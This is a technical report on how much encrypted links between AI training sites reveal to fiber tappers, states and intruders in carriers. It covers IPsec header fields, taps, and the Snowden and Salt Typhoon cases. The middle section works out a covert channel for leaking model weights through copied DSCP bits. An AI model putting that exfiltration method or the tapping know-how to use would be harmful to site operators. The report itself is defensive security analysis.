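- A carrier can change the capacity of some flexible OTN circuits without interrupting them. If it adjusts capacity to follow demand, an observer who can read the overhead may see the changes. Lighting extra wavelengths for a large run would also be visible.
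- The overhead includes fault signals. With path encryption, an observer may be able to tell when the circuit fails and recovers, even though the normal rhythm of training is hidden.

A buyer therefore needs to know where in the equipment the encryption takes place, because "encrypted optical link" could describe a link that hides the training step completely or one that shows the start and end of every packet.

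### Comparing the layers

| Encryption | Visible addresses | Volume visible to a fiber tapper | Reach across carriers | Speeds in 2025 and 2026 | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical, per span | Identifiers of optical interfaces | Constant rate | Usually within one operator's network | The ITU standard covers 100 to 800 Gbps Ethernet signals | Very low, according to vendors |
| Optical, end to end | Identifiers of the circuit's two ends | Constant rate, if the whole payload is encrypted | Several carriers, if they forward OTN frames intact | Several hundred Gbps per wavelength, according to vendors | Very low, according to vendors |
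| MACsec | Hardware addresses of the two devices | Size and timing of every frame | Possible where carriers forward Ethernet frames intact | 10, 100 and 400 Gbps | Too small to measure, according to Microsoft |
| IPsec tunnel | IP addresses of the two encryptors | Size and timing of every packet | Any carrier, including on the public internet | Depends on the encryptor and the number of tunnels | Small in hardware, larger in software |

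Encryption speeds are less certain for the optical layer than for MACsec. An ITU standard covers 800 Gbps, but some vendors may not sell encryption at that rate. AWS's *Implementing encryption in transit across connectivity patterns with VPC Encryption Controls* lists MACsec at all three speeds for dedicated connections to Amazon's cloud at selected locations, and IP Infusion's *MACsec* advertises it on 100 and 400 Gbps routers.

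### What cloud operators say they use

Amazon Web Services (AWS) reports that it uses both optical encryption and MACsec by default, within and between its regions (groups of nearby data centers). Traffic between customers' virtual networks in different regions gets another layer of AES-256 encryption before it leaves AWS buildings. AWS does not specify which links have optical encryption or whether the cipher covers the whole payload, so it is unclear whether a tapper could see the traffic pattern.

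Microsoft relies on MACsec, which its *Encryption overview* states is on by default for all Azure traffic within and between regions. The overview does not mention optical encryption. If MACsec is the lowest layer of encryption on a link, someone tapping the link can see the size and timing of its frames. The overview also does not mention the AI WAN that joins Microsoft's Fairwater training sites, and that network may be protected differently.

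Google uses its own protocol, PSP, to encrypt traffic within and between its data centers. PSP gives each connection its own key and can run on servers' network cards, according to Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit*. Google argues that this kind of encryption removes the need to trust the lower layers of the network.

That argument is strong for content, since the data stays encrypted in the routers between servers, but weaker for traffic patterns. Those routers need readable addresses to deliver the packets, so a tapper could learn which machines are communicating unless a tunnel or lower-layer encryption hides the headers.

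Facebook, now part of Meta, took a similar approach to Google's. A talk summary from the engineering conference @Scale describes a rule, enforced by the servers at each end, that all traffic crossing "unsafe" links must use TLS, the protocol that protects secure websites. TLS encrypts the contents of a connection but leaves IP addresses readable.

These practices apply to the operators' own networks. Customers who connect their own sites to a cloud may have less protection. Microsoft says it does not encrypt traffic by default on ExpressRoute, its private connection service. According to Google Cloud's *MACsec for Cloud Interconnect overview*, MACsec on Google's equivalent service protects traffic only as far as Google's edge router, and Google recommends adding IPsec or TLS. AWS notes that some customers run an IPsec tunnel over their dedicated connection because MACsec ends at each hop.

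Combining layers makes sense because the outermost layer determines what someone tapping the fiber sees, while the inner layers still protect the data once the outer one is removed. For example, two training sites could run an IPsec tunnel between their own encryptors and have the carrier encrypt the whole optical payload. Someone tapping the fiber would then see a constant stream. An intruder in the carrier's optical equipment could see the size and timing of the IPsec packets but could not read the gradients.

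If the sites instead used dark fiber and ran their own end-to-end optical encryption, the fiber's owner would have no equipment that could decrypt the payload. The tunnel would then mainly guard against a fault in the optical encryption or the theft of its keys.

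## Which fields does a network encryptor leave readable?

The outer header of an IPsec tunnel packet contains the two encryptors' addresses and other values, some of which the encryptor copies from the packet it is hiding. *Security Architecture for the Internet Protocol* (Kent and Seo, 2005) specifies where each value comes from. The table lists the main readable fields of an IPv4 tunnel packet.

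| Field | Source of its value | Why devices need it | What an observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and destination addresses | Tunnel settings | Routers use them to forward the packet | Which two encryptors are communicating |
| Service class (DSCP), 6 bits | Copied from the original packet, or fixed | Routers use it to decide which packets go first | How urgent the sender considers the packet |
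| Congestion bits (ECN), 2 bits | Copied from the original packet | Routers can signal congestion without dropping packets | Whether the packet has met congestion so far |
| Total length | New | The receiver needs to know where the packet ends | The approximate size of the original packet |
| Don't-fragment flag | Copied, set or cleared | Routers need to know whether they may split the packet | A little about the sender's software, if copied |
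| Fragment identifier and offset | New | The receiver uses them to reassemble a split packet | That the packet was too big for part of the route |
| Time to live | New | Routers discard packets that are going round in circles | Roughly how many routers the packet has passed |
| Security parameters index (SPI), 32 bits | Chosen by the receiving encryptor | The receiver uses it to find the right keys | Which packets belong to the same tunnel, and when the keys change |
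| Sequence number, 32 bits | Counter in the sending encryptor | The receiver uses it to reject old packets that an attacker sends again | How many packets the tunnel has carried |

The sequence number lets an observer count packets even after missing most of them. In the two-site example, each gradient exchange takes about 222 million packets of 9,000 bytes in each direction. If one tunnel carries them all, someone who catches one packet before the exchange and one after it can subtract the sequence numbers and multiply by the packet size to get the 2 TB that the site sent.

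Hopps points out that ESP only requires sequence numbers to increase, so an encryptor could skip some to make the packet count unreliable. But the aggregation mode Hopps specifies, which packs pieces of several packets into one, requires the numbers to increase by exactly one each time.

The congestion bits can reveal congestion inside a site's network. They have four values: one means the sender does not support congestion marks, two mean it does, and the fourth means a router has marked the packet because of congestion. *Tunnelling of Explicit Congestion Notification* (Briscoe, 2010) requires encryptors to copy these bits unchanged in normal operation. If a switch inside site A marks a packet before it reaches the encryptor, the mark also appears in the outer header, and an observer can tell that the site's own network is congested.

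### How priority bits separate gradients from other traffic

DSCP (differentiated services code point) is a number from 0 to 63 that marks a packet for a particular kind of treatment. A carrier might forward packets with one value ahead of everything else, and drop packets with another value first when a link fills up. A late gradient can leave thousands of chips waiting, but a checkpoint can usually arrive late without delaying anything, so the operator of two training sites has good reason to give them different values.

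Suppose the operator gives gradients, monitoring data and checkpoints different DSCP values, and the encryptor copies those values into the unencrypted outer header. Site A then sends a 14 TB checkpoint in the quiet periods between gradient exchanges. The link stays full for about 45 seconds and nearly all the packets are the same size, so an observer who could see only packet sizes and times, and not the DSCP values, would lose track of the training steps.

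The observer can use the copied values to sort the packets by class. One class still appears for 5 seconds in every 20, another fills the gaps, and a third carries a little data every few seconds. The observer can guess fairly easily what each class contains from its volume and timing, even though the values do not identify the traffic.

Putting each traffic class in its own tunnel would not hide more from an observer. Black (2000), in *Differentiated Services and Tunnels*, notes that an observer can learn as much from the DSCP values in one tunnel as from several parallel tunnels. Black still recommends separate tunnels because routers may send urgent packets ahead of earlier ones, and an encryptor that checks for replayed packets tolerates only limited reordering. The firewall maker Stormshield warns in its guide *Managing the DSCP field* that legitimate packets may be lost this way.

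Operators also run several tunnels between the same sites to spread traffic across processors and network paths. One processor may be too slow to encrypt all the traffic, and carriers' routers often keep each tunnel on a single path so that its packets stay in order. Each tunnel has its own SPI and packet counter.

How much an observer learns from telling the tunnels apart depends on how the encryptors divide traffic among them. If they send packets over eight tunnels in turn, all eight show the same pattern and the observer learns almost nothing more. If they send all traffic between a given pair of servers through the same tunnel, which avoids reordering, each tunnel shows the activity of a particular group of servers. A fault that stops only some of the servers could then appear as a drop in traffic in one tunnel but not the other seven.

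### Bypass in government encryptors

Bypass means copying selected information around the encryption, from the protected (red) side to the readable (black) side or back. The US military uses encryptors based on HAIPE (High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor), a stricter version of IPsec. Public papers about these encryptors show the drawbacks of strictly limiting bypass.

*Integrated Services Provisioning Across Cryptographic Boundaries*, a 2006 Boeing paper by Brewer, Ayyagari and Foster, describes the rules in version 2.0 of the HAIPE specification. Only the DSCP and ECN bits, eight per packet, could pass from the red (unencrypted) side to the black (encrypted) side, and only the two ECN bits could pass the other way. Later versions may have different rules.

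These limits prevent applications from reserving capacity in the black network. Normally an application can use the Resource Reservation Protocol (RSVP) to ask every router on the route to set aside capacity, for example for a voice call. A HAIPE encryptor sends these requests through the tunnel like any other data, so the routers in between cannot read them or reserve the capacity. According to Brewer and colleagues, the limits minimize readable information to protect against traffic analysis and denial of service. They expected the NSA to resist any wider bypass.

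They found a way to reserve capacity using only the permitted bits. They set aside one DSCP class for traffic that needed guaranteed capacity, and programmed the first router outside the encryptor to set up a reservation when it received packets in that class. Their testbed had seven machines and used ordinary Linux IPsec to simulate the HAIPE devices.

A server behind an encryptor can use a packet's priority bits to send instructions to a device outside. Isode's *S5066 APP6 IP Crypto Control* (2024), a specification for military radio links, uses all six bits of the priority field (DSCP) this way. Four give the priority of the data, one indicates whether the radio server should use a service that resends lost data, and one indicates whether it should deliver the data in order.

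Turning bypass off completely can slow traffic on a busy shared network. Without DSCP, the carrier's routers cannot distinguish gradients from file copies and may delay either. Without ECN, they can signal congestion only by dropping packets, which the servers must resend.

### Why copied bits are a covert channel

A covert channel carries information across a security boundary through a mechanism not intended for that purpose. Here, malicious software at site A could send information by setting the headers of outgoing packets. An accomplice tapping the fiber outside the site could then read the header bits that the encryptor copies unencrypted, without needing a key.

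Briscoe explains that IPsec cannot protect these bits because routers must be able to change them along the way, so the encryptor has to leave them out of its cryptographic calculations. If the encryptor at site A copies them to the outer header, someone inside site A can signal to someone on the route. If the encryptor at site B copies them from the outer header to the inner one, someone on the route can signal to a machine inside site B.

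Routers along the route use ECN to signal congestion to the receiver, but IPsec is meant to close this kind of path. As a compromise, the IPsec standard lets ECN carry two bits per packet outward and one inward, which Briscoe describes as a manageable risk. Copying DSCP as well raises the outward total to eight bits per packet. Kent and Seo prohibit copying DSCP inward by default, because an attacker could change the outer value to disrupt other traffic at the receiving site.

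The most that the six DSCP bits could carry on a full 400 Gbps link with 9,000-byte packets is:

- Packets per second: 400 billion ÷ (9,000 × 8) ≈ 5.56 million
- Covert data rate: 5.56 million × 6 bits ≈ 33 Mbps

This channel carries only one covert bit for every 12,000 bits of traffic, but a training run sends a lot of traffic. In the two-site example, the model's weights take up 2 TB, the same as one gradient exchange, so leaking them through the DSCP bits of the gradient packets would take at least 12,000 exchanges, or about 2.8 days.

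A real channel would almost certainly be slower than 33 Mbps, a figure that assumes the link is always full, the malicious software controls every packet, all 64 values reach the tapper unchanged and the tapper misses nothing. The site's switches and the carrier's routers may overwrite values they do not recognize. A rapid mix of 64 values would also look strange to anyone monitoring the headers. But the readable sequence numbers would help the tapper put packets in order and notice gaps, and 1,500-byte packets would raise the limit to 200 Mbps.

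The simplest countermeasure is to give every packet in a tunnel the same outer DSCP value. Kent and Seo allow administrators to do this, and Stormshield recommends setting an arbitrary value when users need more security. An operator that needs a few traffic classes can allow only four values, which limits the channel to two bits per packet, or about 11 Mbps.

Operators should check whether each device copies DSCP from the inner header to the outer one. Briscoe reports that IPsec does not do this by default, but the header tables in Kent and Seo's specification list the field as copied. The specification's default against copying applies to the opposite direction, from the outer header to the inner one. A manual from the firewall maker Clavister shows that products can offer both options.

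In the aggregation mode, Hopps recommends against copying DSCP by default, does not require copying ECN, and rules out copying the don't-fragment flag. However, *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*, from the documentation of the open-source IPsec program strongSwan, warns that a tunnel automatically falls back to the ordinary mode if the other end does not support aggregation.

Fixing the DSCP value seems clearly worthwhile for most dedicated training links. On dark fiber or a leased wavelength, no carrier router reads the value, and the operator can still put gradients first by sorting packets before they reach the encryptor, while their headers are readable. On a shared packet network, an operator who fixes the value gives up the carrier's priority service.

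Clearing the ECN bits would remove another two bits from the channel, but Briscoe considers this security gain tiny compared with the harm that losing congestion signals could do.

Malicious software could still signal by changing the size or timing of packets. Only padding the packets and sending them at a constant rate would hide these signals. Prendergast reviews covert channels that use timing in *Covert Channels over Network Traffic*, written for Australia's defence department. Schulz, Sadeghi and Varadharajan argue that designers of virtual private networks have neglected traffic analysis and covert channels, and that most earlier countermeasures were theoretical or too expensive.

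### Key exchange, routing and error messages

Two encryptors must agree on keys before they can protect data, usually through the Internet Key Exchange protocol (IKE). Kent and Seo require an explicit rule that lets IKE messages pass outside the tunnel. IKE encrypts most of its contents, including the names that identify the devices, but its first messages are readable and show which encryption methods the devices propose. An observer can also see when each exchange happens.

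Each key change brings a new SPI and restarts the sequence numbers, so it is visible in the data packets too. Its timing can reveal how much data the sites are sending, because an encryptor with a plain 32-bit counter has to change keys before sending about 4.3 billion packets. If the two training sites divided their traffic evenly among eight tunnels, each tunnel would need new keys roughly every 52 minutes, and less often if training slowed down. Using a 64-bit counter and changing keys on a fixed schedule would remove this clue.

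Error messages from the carrier's routers also arrive outside the tunnel. When a packet is too big, a router can reply with the largest size it can forward and a copy of the start of the rejected packet, including the outer header. Anyone can forge such a reply because the encryptor cannot authenticate it. The encryptor may pass the size limit on to the servers behind it, so someone in the carrier's network can influence those servers.

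Kent and Seo write that ignoring these messages can also disrupt service, since some are genuine. They require the encryptor to have a setting to accept or reject each type, and suggest a minimum packet size so that a forged message cannot force it to send tiny packets. An operator that controls the whole route can set the packet size by hand and ignore the messages.

Network operators use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which internet addresses they can reach, and anyone can look up these announcements. If the encryptors at the ends of a tunnel have public addresses, the announcements show which network each encryptor belongs to and when the route to it changes or disappears. A route's disappearance can reveal that the tunnel has lost its connection.

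The sites' own routing messages contain the servers' address ranges, so the operator has to send these messages through the tunnel to hide those addresses. On dark fiber or a private wavelength, the encryptors can use private addresses and fixed routes, so nobody needs to announce routes.

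## What do states gain by tapping fiber that carries encrypted traffic?

An outsider needs a copy of the signal to use its readable headers and packet timing. States have more ways to get one than other observers do, because they can keep a tap running for years and order a carrier to help.

### Where can someone copy the light?

Anyone who reaches a fiber along its route can tap it by bending it until a little light leaks out. *Machine Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Optical Fiber Monitoring* (2022) considers this the easiest way to tap a fiber undetected, since the clip-on device it needs is sold commercially. The paper cites a tap discovered on Verizon's network in 2003 that had given someone a mutual fund company's quarterly figures before they were published. A tapper in the field still has to find the right strand in the right cable, power the equipment and get the copied data out.

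Amplifier sites are more convenient to tap. Long land routes need an amplifier roughly every 80 km, usually in an unstaffed hut where the strands come out of the ground. Undersea cables come ashore at landing stations, where every fiber in the cable enters one building.

The easiest place to tap a fiber is usually a carrier's building, if the carrier cooperates or a legal order compels it. The building has power, space and spare capacity to carry the copied traffic away. The carrier's records show which wavelength belongs to which customer, and its technicians can install a splitter during planned maintenance. They can also configure a router to copy packets to another port, which takes no light from the fiber.

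Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, described such an arrangement in 2006. He said splitters in AT&T's San Francisco building sent a copy of the light to a room the NSA controlled. Hackers such as the Salt Typhoon group have since shown that an outsider can get into carriers' equipment without the carriers' cooperation or a court order.

### What can monitoring for lost light detect?

Operators commonly check fiber with an optical time-domain reflectometer (OTDR), which sends pulses down the fiber and measures the light scattered back. A tap that takes 10% of the light causes a loss of about 0.46 decibels (dB), which a careful operator might notice, but a 1% tap causes a loss of only 0.04 dB, about the same as an ordinary splice joining two fibers. *Monitoring of Optical Networks Using Correlation-Aided Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2023) notes that much network equipment now has built-in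 OTDRs, but that they measure only loss and find problems only after they occur.

More sensitive methods exist in the laboratory. *Eavesdropper localization for quantum and classical channels via nonlinear scattering* (2023) describes a method that creates tiny sound waves at chosen points in a fiber and measures how they interact with light. It located taps to within centimeters, even when they took as little as 1% of the light, which a commercial OTDR could not match. It also distinguished between standard fibers from three manufacturers, so it could help expose a piece of fiber that an attacker had spliced in. But the method examines one short stretch at a time, so checking all of a 1,100 km route would take a very large number of measurements.

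Another approach uses the modern receivers that many long-distance links already have. These continuously track the light's polarization (the direction in which its waves vibrate), and polarization changes when someone moves the fiber. *Real-Time Monitoring of Cable Break in a Live Fiber Network* (2023) reports that polarization changes around a real cable break were much stronger than any in the preceding weeks. Such receivers can sense earthquakes and ocean movements over more than 9,000 km, according to *Impact of Terminal Noise on Polarization Rotation Vector for Sensing Applications* (2026).

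Changes in the light's polarization might reveal someone handling the cable to install a tap, but a tap that stays still after installation would disturb the light very little. Traffic, wind and repair crews also shake cables, so the operator has to work out which disturbances matter. Researchers are training software to do this, and *Variational Autoencoder Domain Adaptation for Cross-System Generalization in ML-Based SOP Monitoring* (2026) addresses how to make software trained on one system work on another.

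None of these methods helps much against a tap in the carrier's building. The operator may have taken its first measurements after the tap was there, and a router that copies packets causes no optical loss. A customer that leases a wavelength usually cannot test the fiber, and the carrier's amplifiers make up for small losses before the light reaches the customer. Monitoring is most useful to a dark-fiber customer worried about someone opening the conduit.

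### Tempora, Upstream and MUSCULAR

Most of what the public knows about state fiber tapping comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013.

In an operation codenamed Tempora, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, attached probes to 200 cables, each carrying 10 Gbps, according to press reports on the documents. SiliconANGLE (2013) puts the total at a theoretical 21.6 petabytes a day. The Independent reports that GCHQ could process data from at least 46 cables at a time. It kept content for up to three days and metadata for up to 30, according to Human Rights Watch. Security Affairs reports that companies gave access under secret agreements with the government and that GCHQ filtered the traffic with about 40,000 search terms.

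The British government has neither confirmed nor denied Tempora, but in March 2015 a parliamentary committee described GCHQ's bulk interception. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a 2021 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, summarizes the committee's account. About 100,000 channels, called bearers, connect the global internet, and each cable may carry several. One GCHQ system compared the traffic on a very small percentage of bearers with a list of identifiers, such as email addresses, and automatically discarded whatever did not match. Another ran more complex searches on a smaller set of bearers.

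The leaked and official accounts are fairly consistent. 10 Gbps is more typical of one bearer than of a whole cable, so the "200 cables" reported in the press were probably 200 bearers, or 0.2% of the total. The court ruled that Britain's system at the time violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body authorized the interception.

The NSA has acknowledged Upstream, which collects communications from American carriers' cables and equipment. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) explains how it works. The law compels companies that run the internet's main long-distance links to help, so no one has to tap a cable secretly. The government sends these companies identifiers linked to foreign targets. Filters first remove traffic that appears to be purely domestic, then pick out communications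 that contain one of the identifiers.

MUSCULAR most resembles a tap on training sites because it copied traffic between data centers of the same company. The Washington Post reported in October 2013 that the NSA and GCHQ were using it to tap the links between Google's data centers and those between Yahoo's. IEEE Spectrum cites an NSA document dated 9 January 2013 that puts the total at more than 181 million records in 30 days, including text, audio and video as well as metadata. An extract on La Quadrature du Net's *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* shows that the British operators let the NSA contribute 100,000 search terms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google 'outraged' by NSA targeting of international data centers* points out that the secret US intelligence court did not oversee the tapping because it took place outside the United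 States.

| Program | Evidence from leaks | Official position |
|---|---|---|
| Tempora | Number of cables, storage periods, company agreements | Britain neither confirms nor denies it, but has described bulk interception in general |
| Upstream | Collection from carriers' cables in the US | The NSA acknowledges it, and an oversight board has described it |
| MUSCULAR | Record counts and search terms, backed by the Post's interviews with officials | Not among the operations that the European court lists as acknowledged |

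Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013) reports that Google's chief legal officer complained of interception from "our private fiber networks". Using private links had not protected the data, because much of it was unencrypted. Google had already told the Post in September 2013 that it was speeding up a project to encrypt traffic between its data centers. Microsoft made a similar promise in December 2013, and Yahoo announced in April 2014 that it had finished encrypting traffic between its own data centers. Large cloud operators now encrypt traffic between their sites by default, so a tap like MUSCULAR would collect little readable content.

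### Who can make a carrier help in 2026?

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which authorizes Upstream, allows targeting only of non-US persons believed to be outside the United States, so it does not allow collection aimed at an American developer's link between two American sites. A developer based abroad could be a target if its traffic crosses an American carrier's network.

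Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued under a one-year certification that the intelligence court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the certification's end date as 17 March 2027.

The lapse has tested how far the program depends on carriers. Some had indicated that they might stop taking part if the law expired, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported in April. In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that collection had not fallen substantially. He still wanted a quick renewal so that companies would not start to refuse, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew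 Section 702?*

In 2024, Congress widened the range of companies that must assist, adding providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications. Critics feared that the new definition could cover almost any business. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the oversight board relayed the Justice Department's assurance in a 2026 report that the department applies the wider definition only to services that an earlier court ruling excluded. Outsiders would find that assurance hard to check, and the board had only one member when it issued the report. A critic quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) said it was "not a real" board report.

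Under rules adopted in August 2025, the US Federal Communications Commission will presumptively deny undersea cable licenses to applicants controlled by foreign adversaries, including China and Russia. The rules also restrict leases of capacity to such companies and bar equipment the commission considers a security risk. They make it harder for a hostile state to get access through ownership, but they do not cover overland fiber between two American sites.

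If both sites are in the same country, a foreign state cannot compel the carriers between them, so it would need a spy, a physical tap or a way into a carrier's systems. If one site is abroad, the government there can usually order the local carrier to cooperate.

### What does a tap yield once the traffic is encrypted?

Encryption defeats the kind of search that GCHQ's first system ran. An email address inside an encrypted packet looks like random data, so it matches nothing on the list, and the system would discard the packet. To follow a training run, an agency has to choose the link in advance, identifying it by the encryptors' addresses or the carrier's circuit number.

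A state that taps the fiber can record the traffic's volume and timing for years. These records show when the link came into use, how its traffic grew, and when the traffic stopped or its pattern changed. That could help an observer infer what the sites are doing. Optical encryption of the whole payload would hide most of this information from someone tapping the fiber.

The agency can also store the ciphertext in the hope of decrypting it later. It might find a flaw in the encryptor, or a future quantum computer might break the method the two encryptors used to agree on keys. Stealing an encryptor's long-term key would usually not be enough, because IKE can create temporary keys for each session, which the devices then delete. Cryptographers expect AES-256 itself to withstand quantum computers, and operators can already choose key-exchange methods designed to withstand them too.

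A stored recording also loses value while the agency waits, since newer models will probably have overtaken the stolen one. Most of the recording would be gradients, and to rebuild the model from them, the agency would need almost every exchange in both directions, the starting parameters and the exact rule for updating them. A copy of the finished weights would be far more useful, and at 2 TB it would fit on one hard drive.

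### What would it take to store the two-site traffic?

In the two-site example, the sites together send 17.3 PB a day, about 80% of the theoretical daily flow reported for Tempora's 200 cables.

The estimates below assume eight tunnels, packets of 9,000 bytes, 16 bytes to record the time and size of each packet, and 100 bytes for each flow record.

| What the observer keeps, in both directions | Per day | Over 100 days |
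|---|---|---|
| All the encrypted data | 17.3 PB | 1.7 exabytes |
| Time and size of every packet | 31 TB | 3.1 PB |
| A record for each tunnel every 0.1 seconds | 1.4 GB | 140 GB |
| A record for each tunnel every minute | 2.3 MB | 230 MB |

Storing all the traffic would fill about 580 hard drives of 30 TB every day. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte, enough drives for 100 days of traffic would cost about $35 million, not counting servers, buildings and electricity. A large state could afford that for one important link, but hardly for every link a carrier runs.

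Flow records take very little storage. Records made once a minute would not separate the 20-second training steps, but they would still show when a run started, stopped or slowed down. Records made every 0.1 seconds would show each exchange, and 100 days of them would fit on an ordinary laptop.

### Do modern signals and sheer volume prevent bulk collection?

Cables have become much faster since the Snowden documents. The transatlantic cable MAREA can carry about 200 Tbps, roughly 100 times the combined rate of the 200 cables reported for Tempora. An agency that copied everything on such a cable would need comparable capacity to move the copy elsewhere. The committee's account of British practice suggests GCHQ was already selective when cables were far slower.

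High-capacity links also use coherent signals, which encode data in the strength and phase of the light and in two polarizations. A tapper needs a compatible receiver for each wavelength, and some manufacturers use their own signal formats. The receiver needs a fairly clean signal, which is hard to get from a small leak of light.

This is a much smaller obstacle for an intelligence agency than for an amateur. A tap that takes 1% of the light receives about as much as would remain after 100 km of fiber, which is not much longer than the usual distance between amplifiers. Amplifying the tapped light adds noise, but a tapper close to site A could still receive a cleaner signal than site B does after 1,100 km. An agency can also buy the same model of receiver that its target uses, and inside a carrier's building it may not have to decode leaked light at all.

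The volume of traffic is a strong reason not to store the content of every link, but it does little to prevent a state from watching a particular training run. If the sites use MACsec on eight 400 Gbps wavelengths and spread the traffic evenly, one wavelength is enough to reveal the rhythm of training. The tapper can count bytes on the spot and discard the data. Sending out records for all eight tunnels every 0.1 seconds would take only about 130 kilobits per second, which a mobile phone connection can easily carry.

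## What can an intruder inside a telecom carrier see and change?

An intruder who controls a carrier's routers and management systems can look up a customer's circuit in the carrier's records, then delay, divert or stop its traffic without going near the cable. Someone who taps a fiber, by contrast, has to find the right strand and can then only copy the light that passes.

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, gained this kind of access. The group breached at least nine major US telecom and broadband companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026).

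### How the intruders used carriers' routers

Agencies from 13 countries described the intrusions in a joint advisory, NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025). They found victims in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and elsewhere. The hackers targeted telecom, government, transport, hotel and military networks, focusing on major carriers' large backbone routers and the routers that connect carriers to their customers. The agencies do not call the hackers Salt Typhoon, because their findings only partly overlap with what security companies report under that name.

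The hackers have been active since at least 2021. The investigations behind the advisory from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, continued through July 2025 (CISA, 2025), so the campaign lasted at least three and a half years. The agencies describe "persistent, long-term access" but do not say how long the hackers stayed in any one carrier's network.

The agencies say the hackers had considerable success with publicly known flaws. Investigators had not seen them use a zero-day, a flaw the manufacturer does not yet know about. But the agencies call the means of entry a "critical information gap". Cisco Talos, the research arm of the equipment maker Cisco, found evidence in only one of the US cases that the hackers had probably exploited a Cisco flaw.

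Once inside, the hackers misused functions that network engineers need for everyday work:

- Traffic mirroring sends a copy of the traffic on one port to another port. Engineers use it to find faults.
- Packet capture saves selected packets to a file. The hackers used it to collect traffic from the networks of specific internet providers' customers.
- Tunnels can carry stolen data out of the network in a form that looks like ordinary traffic between carriers.
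- Routing changes can send traffic through equipment that the hackers control.

These functions are part of the router's software, so a customer that monitors its fiber for taps would not notice them.

In one case the agencies describe in detail, the hackers captured network administrators' encrypted login messages. A router's configuration contained the key in a form that is easy to reverse. The hackers could have decrypted the logins and used them to take over more equipment, but investigators stopped them before they went further.

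The hackers also deleted logs and turned off logging, and they broke into mail servers and administrators' accounts to see whether anyone had noticed them. A carrier's statement that it has found no intruder is therefore fairly weak evidence that there is none.

### What did Salt Typhoon take?

In November 2024 the FBI and CISA confirmed that hackers had stolen call records from several US carriers. In June 2025 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the FBI reported that hackers, probably Salt Typhoon, had copied the configuration files of three network devices at a Canadian telecom company. The evidence for other kinds of data varies.

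| Data | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Customers' call records | The FBI and CISA confirmed the theft |
| Private communications of certain people in government and politics | The FBI and CISA confirmed that the hackers gained access |
| Information covered by court-ordered US surveillance requests | The FBI and CISA confirmed that the hackers copied some |
| Packets from specific internet providers' customers | The joint advisory describes the collection as something the hackers do |
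| Router configurations | The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the FBI reported the theft from one Canadian company, probably by Salt Typhoon |
| Network diagrams, inventories, customer records and metadata | The joint advisory lists them as data the hackers "may target" |
| Flow records | The joint advisory mentions them only as a way to detect the hackers |

Call records show who called whom, when and for how long, and flow records show much the same for data traffic. The theft shows that a state-backed group will take metadata in bulk, but not that the group took records of traffic between data centers.

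Someone with administrative control of a router can generally read its configuration and may be able to reach the systems that hold the carrier's inventories. A customer should assume that a long-term intruder could have seen both.

### What does a carrier have that a fiber tap cannot provide?

A tap captures only traffic sent after it is installed. Carriers may keep flow records for weeks or months, so an intruder who gets into those records can look back at a training run that has already finished.

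Large carriers often log only a sample of packets, perhaps one in a thousand. In the two-site example, each gradient exchange takes about 222 million packets in each direction. The sample would still contain about 222,000 of them, enough to estimate the volume to well within 1%.

Routers also keep a running total of the bytes that cross each port. If the router updated that total every second, an intruder who read it that often would see it rise for 5 seconds and then stay nearly flat for 15. The intruder would not need to capture packets and would have almost no data to smuggle out.

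The circuit inventory is the carrier's list of what each customer has bought. An entry typically gives the customer's name, the two buildings it connects, the data rate and the date the circuit went into service. An intruder who saw an order for eight 400 Gbps wavelengths between Wisconsin and Atlanta would learn, months before any training started, that the customer planned to move a lot of data between them. A state that taps fiber could also use the inventory to find which of many thousands of circuits to watch.

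A carrier's network diagrams and configurations can reveal which routers a customer's traffic crosses, where the backup path runs and what the network does when a link fails. Public maps show some cable routes, but rarely which customers use them.

The main difference from a tap is that an intruder with administrative access to a router can discard some or all of a customer's packets, hold them in a queue or send them on a longer route. A detour of 1,000 km adds about 5 milliseconds in each direction. The encryptor's authentication check would still reject any false gradients the intruder inserted.

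Diverting all the traffic to an intruder's own equipment would be hard to hide. During an exchange, the two-site link carries 3.2 Tbps each way, and few detours have that much spare capacity. Discarding packets requires no extra capacity and could look like an ordinary fault. Synchronous training runs are particularly sensitive to lost packets because all the chips may have to wait for the missing data.

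### How exposed is each type of link?

The type of service determines how much of this an intruder can do remotely.

| Service | Traffic records | Customer and route records | Remote copying | Remote interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel over the internet | Flow records at each carrier on the route | Each site's internet connection, but not necessarily the tunnel between them | Encrypted packets with readable outer headers | Drop, delay or divert packets |
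| Carrier virtual network | Flow records and port totals | All the customer's connected sites and how they reach each other | Packets, which are readable unless the customer encrypts them | Drop, delay or divert packets, or connect an outside device to the network |
| Wavelength service | Usually no flow records, but some optical terminals count frames | Both buildings, the data rate and the optical route | Possible with some optical equipment | Switch off or reroute the wavelength |
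| Dark fiber | None from the provider | Cable route, splice points and building entrances | None through the provider's equipment | None through the provider's equipment |

Dark fiber removes most of the remote exposure because the provider has no equipment on the customer's strands. An intruder could still steal the provider's route records and give them to someone who can visit the cable. The customer's own optical terminals and routers also become targets, and the customer has to defend them without a carrier's help.

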